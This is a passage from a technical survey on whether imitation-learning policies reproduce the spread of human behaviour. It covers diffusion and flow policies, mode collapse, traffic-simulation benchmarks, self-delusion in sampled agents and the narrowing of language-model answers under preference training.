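where $\alpha_\tau = \bar\alpha_\tau/\bar\alpha_{\tau-1}$. At each level it subtracts some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise of size $\sigma_\tau$, except at the last level, where it adds none.

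It may seem odd that squared error works here, when it steers a car into the middle of an obstacle. The network does predict an average, but an average that depends on the noisy action it sees. Take experts who steer to −1 or +1 equally often. If the noisy value is $x$, the average clean action consistent with it is

$$\mathbb{E}[a\mid a_\tau = x] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x}{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\right).$$

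For $x = 0.5$, the best guess is 0.05 when $\bar\alpha_\tau = 0.01$, 0.61 when it is 0.5, and 0.9998 when it is 0.9. Under heavy noise the best guess is close to the obstacle, but the policy takes only a small step towards it. As the noise falls, the best guess for a sample slightly to the right moves close to +1, and the policy settles there. By symmetry, half of the samples end up on each side. If 70% of the experts go right, the guesses are shifted to the right from the start, and a perfect network taking small enough steps sends 70% of its samples to that side.

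*Flow* policies work similarly. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes how the network learns the direction from a noise sample $z$ to the action $a$, and the policy follows that direction step by step. The path is deterministic, so all the variety in the actions comes from the starting noise.

Diffusion training optimizes a bound on the likelihood rather than the likelihood itself. Sampling is also slow. In the kitchen test below, the largest network produced about 4 actions a second with 50 noise levels, compared with 181 when it was trained on squared error to output an action directly.

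### An early test in a simulated kitchen

Pearce and colleagues then used 566 human demonstrations, in which people in virtual reality guided a simulated robot arm through four kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. The demonstrations cover 25 task sequences in roughly equal shares. The table gives results for the largest network, averaged over three training runs with 100 attempts each. Diffusion-X and Diffusion-KDE are variants that favour more likely actions.

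| | Completed four tasks | Distance from human task sequences | Distance from human states | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69% | 1.47 | 0.397 | 0.42 |
| Plain diffusion | 77% | 1.35 | 0.340 | 0.44 |
| Diffusion-X | 88% | 1.17 | 0.365 | 0.45 |
| Diffusion-KDE | 89% | 1.31 | 0.418 | 0.43 |
| Humans | 98% | – | 0.223 | 0.56 |

Both distances are Wasserstein distances. *Coverage* is roughly the share of human states that have an agent's state nearby. The human figures in the last two columns come from comparing 100 randomly chosen demonstrations with the full set. They are a slightly demanding target, because the full set includes those 100.

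The diffusion policies completed more tasks, but part of the improvement came from the new network, which reached 69% even with squared error, compared with 44% for the best earlier published result. The coverage figures hardly differ between methods, and all are well below 0.56. That fits the estimate by Datres and colleagues that the kitchen data contain close to one strategy per situation, so the data are a weak test of whether a policy keeps several strategies.

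The choice of first task is a more direct check. People began with the microwave 58% of the time, the kettle 32% and the bottom burner 10%. A diffusion policy with a smaller network chose these first 62%, 30% and 7% of the time, so it reproduced the human frequencies fairly well, including that of the rarest choice.

### Choosing only the likeliest samples

A random draw occasionally produces a bad action, and one bad action can put a robot in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. Diffusion-X reduces this risk by repeating the last noise-removal step several times, which moves samples towards more likely actions. Diffusion-KDE draws 100 actions, estimates how densely the samples cluster around each one, and picks the action with the highest density.

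Choosing the densest spot among the samples can remove the variance that sampling is meant to reproduce. With 100 draws from the commuter's 70–30 split, the motorway gets the most draws almost every time, so the agent would almost never use the side streets. An even split is preserved because chance decides which option gets more draws. In the claw game, both variants still went for each of two equally popular toys, but their behaviour varied less within each choice.

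The kitchen results fit this concern. Compared with plain diffusion, Diffusion-KDE raised the completion rate from 77% to 89% but increased the distance between the visited states and the human ones from 0.340 to 0.418. Coverage fell from 0.44 to 0.43, which is within the noise. Diffusion-X had a better trade-off, with nearly the same success and task sequences closer to the human ones.

*Guidance*, a standard technique in image generation, did much worse. The network learns to predict noise both with and without seeing the situation. When acting, the policy exaggerates the difference between the two predictions by a weight $w$. In an idealised form, it draws from

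$$\pi_w(a\mid o)\;\propto\; p(a\mid o)\left(\frac{p(a\mid o)}{p(a)}\right)^{w},$$

where $p(a)$ is how common the action is overall. An image generator benefits from this, since the picture fits the prompt more closely. For an imitator, it inflates actions that are rare elsewhere.

Pearce and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that makes three moves. It always goes straight, except at the second move, where it turns right 10% of the time. Because right turns are distinctive of that move, the formula raises their probability there to 26% with $w=1$ and 92% with $w=4$.

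In the kitchen, the completion rate fell from 63% without guidance to 61%, 45% and 8% at guidance weights of 1, 4 and 8. The share of attempts that began with the bottom burner, the rarest human choice, rose from 7% to 25%, so strong guidance also distorted the frequencies.

### One draw per step or one per trajectory?

A policy can have the right probabilities at every moment but the wrong variance over a whole trip, as the example of the two junctions showed. Suppose someone drives at 110 km/h on half of their trips and 90 km/h on the other half, holding the same speed for all 100 minutes. Their average speed has a standard deviation of 10 km/h across trips. An agent that can't see its own speed, and each minute independently picks 110 or 90 with equal probability, matches the driver's split at every minute. But its average speed has a standard deviation of only $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$ km/h,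 so nearly all of its trips average close to 100 km/h.

An agent that alternates between sampling "left" and "right" when facing an obstacle makes little progress towards either side. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated city driving without a set route, where a basic diffusion policy could express conflicting left and right decisions but drove inconsistently.

In a second experiment by Pearce and colleagues, the policy that best matched a person's single actions did worse than another policy on longer sequences. They trained policies on 45,000 moments of a skilled person playing the shooting game Counter-Strike, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the policies' actions and the person's. For single actions, clusters with residuals came closest, at 3.8, ahead of Diffusion-X at 4.5. Over two-second sequences, Diffusion-X was closer, at 44.4 compared with 51.8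 for clusters. Distances grow with longer sequences, but the human baseline was below 1 at both lengths, so every policy was far from human play over two seconds. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address correlations between time steps.

The first remedy is to give the agent *history*, a memory of its past actions, which also solved the problem at the two junctions. The driving agent only needs to see its last speed to keep that speed for the rest of the trip, and this restores the full 10 km/h of spread.

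Chess is a clear example because its rules allow a complete description of the current state. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Maia-3, to predict human moves from the position and both players' ratings. Adding the previous seven positions made it substantially more accurate, and going back 31 gave no significant further gain. Past positions matter to human players, even when they have no bearing on the game, because they reveal plans and weaknesses.

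The second remedy is a *latent* variable $c$, a hidden setting that the agent draws once and keeps:

$$P(\tau) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t,c)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

In the driving example, $c$ is "fast" or "slow". *InfoGAIL* uses codes for the same purpose in adversarial training, but here the frequencies of $c$ can come from the data.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, give each simulated road user four numbers, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. They work out these numbers from the real road user's score on each measure, add random noise, and train a flow model to generate motion that fits them. An engineer can then set the numbers by hand or draw them at random.

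The distribution used for random draws has to match the population. Lu and colleagues scale the scores to a variance of 1 and add noise with a variance of 1, so the noisy scores used in training have a variance of about 2. Their assumed population distribution has a variance of only 1, so drawing from it would produce too few unusual drivers. They don't claim that the scores represent what a driver really wants.

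The third remedy is to draw a *chunk*, a short sequence of actions, at once. *Beyond Human Demonstrations* (2025), for example, trains a diffusion policy on chunks of human actions before improving it with reinforcement learning. The actions within a chunk fit together, but the policy may switch to a different behaviour at the next chunk. If the driving agent redraws its speed every ten minutes instead of every minute, the standard deviation across trips rises from 1 to about 3.2 km/h, still far below 10 km/h. Longer chunks raise it further, but the agent then reacts later to surprises.

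*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) combines two of these ideas to simulate traffic. The system first samples one future for the whole scene, described by which spaces will be occupied. It then uses diffusion to generate the movements of all road users together, given that future.

### How do researchers measure the match?

Human-like chess models are normally scored by how often their top move matches the person's move. Maia-3 reached 57.1% on 884,049 positions from online games. The previous best was 55.9%, from a model more than four times as large. No model could reach 100%, because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position.

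Top-move accuracy barely measures spread. The commuter takes the motorway 70% of the time, so a model that gives it a probability of 70% and one that gives it 90% are both right 70% of the time. Their *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of what people did, differs. It is $e^{0.61}\approx 1.84$ for the exact model and $e^{0.76}\approx 2.15$ for the overconfident one, and lower is better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports both accuracy and perplexity. Perplexity is more relevant to reproducing variance, but a good perplexity on single moves doesn't guarantee realistic games.

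Traffic simulators face a more demanding test, because they have to produce whole scenes. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe a benchmark run by the self-driving company Waymo. A simulator receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generates the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. It does this 32 times per scene. For each of nine quantities, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions, the scorers turn the 32 futures into a histogram $q$. They then work out how probable the recorded values $x_t$ are:

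$$m = \exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t)\Big).$$

The final score is a weighted average of $m$ over quantities and scenes, with double weight on collisions and leaving the road.

The same prediction model, replanning ten times a second, scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.421 when it drew varied futures, so the gain came from sampling. Scores have since risen a lot, partly because the scoring has changed. On the 2025 version, Lu and colleagues list 0.7855 for the best system, SMART-R1, and 0.7145 for their own. Assuming that everyone keeps a constant velocity scores 0.3985.

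Copying the recorded future scores 0.8330. A perfect human model would score lower because, without access to the recorded future, it would spread its samples over several futures that the people in the scene might have chosen.

The formula can give a higher score to a simulator with too little variety. Suppose that in each scene 70% of drivers hold one steady speed and 30% hold another. Ignoring any smoothing of the histograms, an exact model scores 0.7 in 70% of scenes and 0.3 in the rest, an average of 0.58. A simulator that always uses the more common speed averages 0.70. Averaging the logarithms over scenes as well would put the exact model ahead. The varied futures still scored higher in the Waymo comparison, so this weakness doesn't always decide the result.

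The histograms also treat the time steps of a simulated future as separate samples. A simulator with some fast drivers and some slow ones can therefore get the same speed score as one whose drivers keep switching between fast and slow. The acceleration score should detect abrupt switches, but not gradual ones.

*RLFTSim* (2026) fine-tunes a traffic simulator with a reward based on the benchmark's own score, so a high score is weaker evidence of realism in general. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a separate check that pools all moving road users and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and real behaviour. This check can show that a simulator has too few fast drivers overall, but not that it puts them in the wrong scenes.

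AutoWorld did well on a different benchmark, nuPlan, which compares the acceleration and jerkiness of simulated and recorded driving. Its deviation from the recordings was 0.266, against 0.318 for the next best system, and its collision figure was 8.1, against 23.8 for the next lowest. But when it generates several futures, it deliberately makes them more varied. If a commuter splits trips 70–30 between two routes, two independent trips would use the same route 58% of the time. A simulator that forced each pair of trips to differ would produce a 50–50 split. Adding variety this way helps find rare situations for testing a self-driving car, but it can distort how common those situations are.

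Avoiding collisions is a separate goal from matching people. As Montali and colleagues note, crashes and close calls occur in real driving, so a simulator that removes them leaves out rare but real human behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared SMART, a model trained by imitation on Waymo's full dataset, with agents that learned mostly through self-play, driving among copies of themselves. A penalty kept the self-play agents close to a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. Among replayed human traffic, SMART caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for the self-play agents. The self-play agents drove more safely, but their lower collision rate doesn't show that they matched people more closely.

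## Why do sampled policies still lose or distort the spread?

Sampling reproduces the human spread only if the policy's probabilities are right, and in trained policies they are often wrong. Some policies drop a strategy that makes up half of their training data, and others act like people but in the wrong circumstances. Many still complete their tasks, so a high success rate doesn't show that the spread is right.

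### Collapse on balanced data

*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* tests diffusion policies on tasks where a policy that copied the demonstrations faithfully would use each strategy equally often. In Push-T, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The researchers started the block 180 degrees from its goal, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. They also paired every demonstration in each training batch with its mirror image, so the policy trained on both directions equally often.

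One experiment trained ten policies from different random starting points and ran each one 50 times. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in the same direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way. The more common direction differed between policies, so the task did not favour either one.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the trained *denoiser*, the network that estimates a clean action from a noisy one, with an exact calculation based on the demonstrations. With the same number of sampling steps, the exact denoiser produced both directions about equally often. From 256 samples of starting noise, it reached 174 different recorded action sequences, while the trained networks reached 2.6 on average. This comparison shows that neither the data nor the sampling steps caused the collapse. The exact denoiser would still make a poor policy in new situations, because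 it can only return recorded actions.

The trained networks responded too weakly to differences in the noise. For the experts who steer to −1 or +1 equally often, at the noise level where $\bar\alpha_\tau = 0.5$, the best guess of the clean action should move from −0.61 to 0.61 as the noisy value moves from −0.5 to 0.5. A network that has learned only 5.6% of that change, and has a small bias of 0.1 to the right, would make guesses from 0.07 to 0.13. These are all on the right, so samples that should have gone left would drift right too.

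In the experiment, the researchers moved the noisy input along the line between the centres of the two strategies, at the noise level where the strategies begin to separate. The exact denoiser's estimate changed by 4.29 and the trained networks' by 0.24, or 5.6% as much.

They trace the weak response to the way diffusion training pairs each action with random noise. Robot actions have few dimensions and lie close together, so clockwise and anticlockwise actions look alike over a wide range of noise levels. When they look alike, the best estimate is close to their average. The network must learn to switch from one shared answer to two separate ones as the noise falls, which is hard with limited data. If it learns the switch poorly, small chance differences in training can push every sample in the same direction.

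The remedy is to pair actions with noise less randomly. For each batch of $B$ actions, the method draws $B$ noise samples as usual, then finds the matching $m$ that minimises the total distance

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|\tilde a_i - \epsilon_{m(i)}\big\|_2,$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is a rescaled action and $\epsilon_{m(i)}$ is its noise. Similar actions then tend to get similar noise, so the noise itself carries a hint about the strategy. Nobody has to label the strategies, and the policy acts exactly as before once trained. The table shows how often each policy used the strategy that the ordinary policy preferred, and how well it did the task.

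| Task | Preferred strategy, ordinary | Preferred strategy, matched noise | Task score, ordinary | Task score, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stacking blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Placing bread | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Fruit onto plate (real robot) | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can into bin (real robot) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

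On two further tasks with four strategies each, the ordinary policy used only three. The matched policy used the fourth in 16% of runs on the first task and 11% on the second, but it succeeded less often overall, with 93% against the ordinary policy's 100% on the first task and 73% against 87% on the second. On the second task, the fourth strategy worked only 40% of the time, though the matched policy tried it only a few times.

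The gains are large, but the averages make the policies look more balanced than they are. The standard error for Push-T is 7.6 percentage points over ten policies, so individual policies typically differed from the 65% average by about 24 points. At least one must still have favoured one direction by three to one or more. All the demonstrations were also split evenly or almost evenly, so the results don't show whether the policies would reproduce a 70–30 split.

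### Smooth networks and sharp choices

A flow policy follows a fixed path from its starting noise to an action, so each starting point leads to one strategy. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *MOSS* that with a perfect flow, the starting points that lead to a strategy have exactly that strategy's share of the probability. An imperfect flow still picks the right strategy if its error is smaller than the distance from the intended action to the boundary between strategies. Starting points that should lead close to the boundary can therefore lead to the wrong strategy. Limited or uneven data, few sampling steps and a smooth network all widen the region where this can happen.

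Smoothness is a problem even with unlimited data. Suppose a policy turns standard normal noise into a steering value, and steering between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. If the steering value changes by at most $L$ for each unit of noise, the policy needs a stretch of noise at least $1/L$ wide to get from one side of the obstacle to the other. With the stretch in the middle, so that both sides are equally common, the probability of a collision is at least

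$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2L}\right)-1,$$

which is 38% for $L=1$, 4% for $L=10$ and 0.4% for $L=100$. The policy can also reduce collisions by moving the stretch out to where noise is rare. With $L=1$ and the stretch between 1.5 and 2.5, it collides only 6% of the time, but it passes on one side 93% of the time and on the other 0.6%. A smooth policy therefore has to give up some safety or some variety.

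Datres and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind and saw the trade-off in their navigation tasks. On tasks with two and four strategies, a flow policy learned sharp changes between strategies and succeeded in 100% and 99% of runs. On two tasks with 16 strategies, the changes were more gradual, and roughly half of the tested starting points between strategies led to invalid paths. The policy succeeded in 47% and 41% of runs. It still used all 16 strategies on one task and 15 on the other, so counting strategies would have made it look nearly perfect.

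Ma and colleagues address this by giving each strategy its own distribution of starting noise. The distributions move apart as the robot nears a point where the strategies diverge, and merge elsewhere. When one strategy made up only 10% of the demonstrations, the policy used it over 90% of the time on request. The designer can therefore set how often the policy uses each strategy, including to match human frequencies, but someone first has to label the strategies and measure how often people use them.

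### Variety that goes unused

Some policies, such as InfoGAIL's, vary their behaviour by varying a code they take as input. In one common design, an encoder compresses each recorded action into a code during training, and the policy rebuilds the action from the code and the situation. When the policy acts, there is no recorded action to compress, so the code is drawn from a standard distribution. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the codes seen in training close to that distribution.

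The penalty also discourages storing information in the code. To specify which of $K$ equally common strategies to use, the code must carry at least $\ln K$ nats about the action, which adds at least $\beta \ln K$ to the loss. With two strategies and $\beta = 10$, this minimum is 6.9. If averaging the two strategies raises the error in rebuilding actions by less than that, ignoring the code gives a lower total loss. Datres and colleagues note that 10 is the default for ACT, a well-known robot policy, and conclude that this setting is likely to produce only one strategy.

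A policy may also learn varied behaviour but be run in a way that removes the variation. Pan and colleagues ran flow policies with the starting noise fixed at zero, so the same situation always led to the same action. Success stayed at 97% on Push-T and 99% in the kitchen, and fell only from 80% to 78% at Tool-Hang. Success rates alone therefore give little reason to keep the random noise. Fixing a code at its average also removes the variation, and the result can be worse if the code has separate values for separate strategies. If −1 means left and +1 means right, the average of 0 is a code that no demonstration produced.

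Extra training terms can also narrow the spread. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) trained a flow policy on a navigation task with four passages. In 100 runs, the policy used the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. When they added a common term that penalises the distance between the policy's finished action and the recorded one, the counts became 10, 36, 40 and 4. The two outer passages lost most of their runs because the added term, much like squared error, favours compromises between recorded actions. Jia and colleagues also found that flow policies on real robots tended to drift towards one strategy when they had few demonstrations or trained for too long.

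### Small errors that add up

Compounding errors, the well-known weakness of cloning, can also distort the spread, even in situations that the demonstrations cover well.

Suppose a driver drifts from the centre of the lane by random amounts and corrects 10% of the deviation each second:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \text{noise}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the car's position settles to a variance of $10^2/(1-0.9^2)$, a standard deviation of about 23 cm. A model that corrects only 5% each second instead of 10% has a standard deviation of about 32 cm, so its variance is nearly double the driver's. Yet the model's squared error in predicting the driver's position one second ahead is only about 1.3% higher than that of a perfect model. A model that corrects too much would vary too little, and a one-step test would miss that too.

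Besides DAgger, one remedy is to disturb the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations show the expert recovering. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this problem from one that can occur even with unlimited data, when the expert knows something the agent doesn't.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

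*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, to explain how a model can predict an expert perfectly and fail as soon as it acts. The expert knows which box is which and always opens the one with the prize.

With no information about where the prize is, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. If the model instead samples its own choice from this prediction and draws box 1, it applies the same inference to that choice and assigns a probability of one to the prize being there, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

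Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens next. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a), \qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The first is right for watching an expert, whose action depends on $\theta$. An agent that chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$ should use the second, which leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, so the agent learns from the results of its actions but not from having taken them.

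In a longer example, one of five slot machines is special and pays out 75% of the time, while the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is special and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A sampler starts by picking a machine at random, which has a 20% chance of being special. The table shows the probability the sampler should assign to that machine being special after one play, and what it assigns if it treats its own choice as the expert's.

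| Result of first play | Own choice counted as evidence | Only the result counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 82% | 43% |
| Doesn't pay out | 33% | 8% |

Even after a loss, the first method rates the machine as more promising than before the play. Once the sampler has settled on a wrong machine, its own choices add an average of about 0.90 nats of false evidence per play in favour of that machine over the special one, while the results remove only about 0.38 nats. The sampler therefore grows more confident in the wrong machine instead of correcting itself.

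The sampler's individual actions still look human, since it favours one machine about as strongly as the expert does, but its returns differ from the expert's. The expert averages 55 payouts in 100 plays whichever machine is special, while the sampler averages about 55 if it has settled on the special machine and 30 if it hasn't. The sampler's returns are therefore lower on average and vary more from one session to the next.

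*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures the problem as the KL divergence from the policy of someone who knows the hidden fact to that of someone who doesn't. This is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) for the two boxes and about 0.38 for the first play in the slot machine example. Retraining on the correct distribution removes the delusion, and this can take little training if the model has already learned the rest of the task from recordings.

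Vuorio and colleagues corrected the inference without asking the expert for new advice. The agent explores by itself and trains a model to infer the hidden fact from what happens. Its exploratory actions don't depend on the true value of the hidden fact, so the model can't learn to treat them as clues. The researchers then use this model to label the expert's recordings with the inferred fact, and train the policy to copy the expert given that label.

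On the slot machines, the method closely matched the ideal policy that learns only from results. Vuorio and colleagues also tested it on three simulated control tasks with hidden facts, such as which button fired which engine of a spacecraft. The method clearly beat ordinary cloning on all three, matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. But the agent needs somewhere safe to explore, and the method assumes the hidden fact stays the same for the whole trajectory.

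This problem complicates the advice to give a sampler a memory of its past actions. The memory helps when the hidden cause of people's speed is habit, but misleads when the cause is a fact about the road. Suppose some people like to drive fast and others don't. A sampler that remembers driving fast should then keep driving fast, to reproduce the spread between trips. Now suppose instead that people slow down when the forecast warns of ice, and the forecast isn't among the sampler's inputs. If the sampler has driven fast so far, it may treat its own speed as evidence that there is no ice. In both cases, fast driving follows fast driving in the recordings.

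A sampler can also learn to rely on a side effect of an earlier action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a classic example in which the recordings show a dashboard brake light. People who are braking usually keep braking, so the imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is on.

### Narrowing in language models

A language model trained to predict human text also samples human behaviour, and Ortega and colleagues argue that it can delude itself in the same way. If it happens to write that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may then treat its own sentence as evidence that they are.

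Further training can also narrow the range of its answers. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to produce answers that people or a grading program score highly. A standard version adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on the KL divergence from the original model. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ its score, the best policy under this objective is

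$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the original model's answers to "Which way would you drive home?" are 70% motorway and 30% side streets, as people's are. If graders score the motorway answer only 0.2 higher, its share rises to about 95% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 99% with $\lambda = 0.05$. The split stays at 70–30 only if the two answers get the same score. Scoring one answer at a time can't reward the split itself, because always giving the best answer gives the highest average score.

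The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training may stop short of it or narrow the answers in other ways. To measure the narrowing in a particular model, one would ask the model the same question many times, ask a sample of people the same question, and compare the two distributions of answers. A test that only marks each answer as good or bad can't detect the narrowing.

### Does variety explain why generative policies succeed?

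Diffusion and flow policies became popular in robotics partly because they can represent several strategies at once. Pan and colleagues found little evidence in their benchmarks that this explains the policies' success, since switching to regression or averaging the sampled actions usually did little harm.

They then looked for what does explain the remaining advantage, by separating three things that a flow policy does. It learns a distribution of actions, it sees added noise during training, and it builds each action in several steps with a training target for every step. They built policies with some of these features but not others:

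| Policy | Learns a distribution | Noise in training | Several trained steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | No | No | Below flow on precise tasks |
| Straight flow | No | Yes | No | About the same as regression |
| Residual regression | No | No | Yes | Worse than regression |
| Minimal iterative policy | No | Yes | Yes | About the same as flow |
| Flow | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

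The minimal iterative policy uses one network $f$ twice. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|f(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\|^2\big],$$

where $o$ is the situation, $a$ the recorded action and $z$ random noise. The network learns to guess the action from the situation alone, and also to clean up a slightly noisy version of the action. To act, the policy makes a first guess $\hat a_0 = f(o,0,0)$ and then refines it with $f(o,0.9\hat a_0,0.9)$. It involves no randomness and takes two network evaluations, against nine for the flow policy. On the hardest of four sets of language-guided tasks it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for squared-error regression.

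This policy would fail on the steering problem. If half the experts go left and half go right, its first prediction is 0, and by symmetry its refined prediction is also 0, which steers into the middle of the obstacle. The policy still matches flow on the benchmarks, which is good evidence that success on them doesn't depend on reproducing several strategies.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from how the policies act in unfamiliar situations. Although all the methods had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, flow and the minimal policy produced more plausible actions than regression did in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. That would help a robot recover from its own small errors before they compound.

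Their results are weaker evidence about what the demonstrations contained. Averaging a policy's actions does no harm if people used only one strategy, or if they used two and the policy has lost one. When Pan and colleagues sampled actions for Push-T from a point where going to either side would work, every sample went to the same side. The same happened in the *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* experiments, where the demonstrations certainly contained two strategies. Datres and colleagues estimate that the standard Push-T data contain close to one strategy per situation, which suggests that people used only one strategy in much of that dataset. But the estimate is an average over situations, so the data could still include a few where people used more than one.

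A deterministic policy can also produce variety across runs. When Pan and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times in the simulated kitchen, regression, the minimal policy, and flow with either random or zero noise all completed the tasks in a similar variety of orders. The policies had apparently learned to switch strategies in response to small differences in what they saw, because there were so few demonstrations for so many possible situations. A deterministic policy would still always do the same thing in exactly the same situation, whereas a person might not.

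### Robustness and decision points

A 2026 experiment in *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* supports generative training for a different reason. Jia, Li and colleagues started the flow from the robot's recent movements instead of random noise, and compared this policy with a regression version that was otherwise the same. Both did well in the conditions they were trained for, but the flow version coped much better when the researchers disturbed the environment.

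This comparison covers only one task, closing a box, and variety can't easily explain the result because the flow policy started from known movements and so had almost no randomness with which to reproduce a human spread. Ordinary flow and diffusion policies, which do start from random noise, were fragile too. When the background textures changed, success fell from 96% to 6% for ordinary flow, from 92% to 2% for diffusion, and from 100% to 38% for the new policy. So regression may be less robust than a well-designed flow policy, but sampling from noise doesn't by itself make a policy robust.

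The MARS policy, from Jia and colleagues, treats the need for variety as something that changes during a task. A robot crossing a room with several doorways has a real choice before it commits to one, and hardly any choice while passing through it. At each moment, the policy starts from

$$a_0 = (1-w)\,a_{\text{recent}} + w\,\epsilon,$$

where $a_{\text{recent}}$ is the robot's recent movement, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $w$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each part of the action. (The real policy applies this to short sequences of movements.) During training, the method finds demonstrations with similar recent movements and measures how much their next movements differ. It penalises the policy if its starting points vary less than that. Otherwise, training pushes $w$ down, because recent movements are an easier starting point than noise.

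On four simulated tasks that allowed more than one strategy, MARS learned faster than ordinary flow and used the strategies about as evenly. The version without noise was unreliable. It sometimes learned fastest, but in the navigation task it often got stuck near an obstacle. On four real-robot tasks, MARS improved average success by about 17% over ordinary flow and cut the time to compute an action from about 28 to 5 milliseconds. The real-robot comparison is small, with ten runs per policy on at least two of the tasks.

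These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, whose benchmarks seem to contain few real choices. Even where there is a real choice of routes, a robot can succeed by always taking the same one, but a simulation of people also has to take each route as often as people do.

Most of these experiments don't test that last requirement. MARS's measure of balance is highest when the policy uses all strategies equally often, and the main measure in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* is the distance from an even split. That makes sense when the demonstrations are evenly split. For the commuter who takes the motorway seven days in ten, an agent that tossed a fair coin would score better on both measures than one that copied the commuter exactly.

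## Does the spread show preferences, mistakes or different people?

An agent can copy the commuter's 70–30 split exactly and still tell us nothing about why the commuter varies. There are at least seven possible reasons:

| Source of variation | What may be happening at the junction | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The routes are equally good and the driver picks on a whim | A small delay on one route settles the choice |
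| Deliberate randomising | The driver varies the route to avoid boredom | Long runs of the same route are rare |
| Differing goals | On some days the driver stops at a shop on the side streets | The choice depends on the errand |
| Differing skill | Some drivers find it hard to join a busy motorway | The choice changes with practice or training |
| Learning | A newcomer is still trying out both routes | Later trips differ from earlier ones |
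| Hidden information | The driver hears a traffic report that the recording leaves out | The driver meets fewer jams than chance would predict |
| Error | The driver misses the turning | The driver turns back |

The reason can matter even if the roads don't change. Suppose the radio warns of a jam on three days in ten, including every day with a real jam. A commuter who always heeds the warning takes the motorway seven days in ten, never gets stuck and averages $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 26 = 21.8$ minutes. An agent that takes the motorway equally often but can't hear the radio averages 26 minutes.

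### Variation between people and within one person

The *law of total variance* separates differences between people from each person's own variation. If $X$ is the quantity we measure and $K$ is the person, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid K]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid K)\big].$$

Suppose half the drivers on a road average 50 km/h and half average 70, and each driver's speed has a standard deviation of 2 km/h. Each driver's average is 10 km/h from the overall mean of 60, so the variance between drivers is 100, while the variance within each driver is 4. The pooled variance is 104, and 96% of it comes from differences between drivers.

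An agent that draws a new speed from the pooled data at every moment matches the overall distribution of speeds but does not drive like any of the drivers. About half of its draws change its speed by roughly 20 km/h, and its long trips all average close to 60 km/h. The same problem arose in the earlier example of trips at 90 or 110 km/h. As in that example, the agent should keep the speed it draws, but here it should also vary that speed slightly, as individual drivers do.

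To measure how much each driver varies, we need several observations of that driver. In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans point out that short snapshots of many people are much easier to get than long records of a few. They compare this with election polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points, we can't tell from such polls whether 2% of voters switched to that candidate, or 6% did and 4% switched away.

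The decomposition also doesn't explain the differences it finds. The slower drivers might prefer a quiet drive, lack confidence, or know about a speed camera.

### Strong preferences or careful choices?

Suppose someone takes the motorway on 90% of days. A Boltzmann policy, in which the odds depend exponentially on reward divided by temperature, fits this choice if

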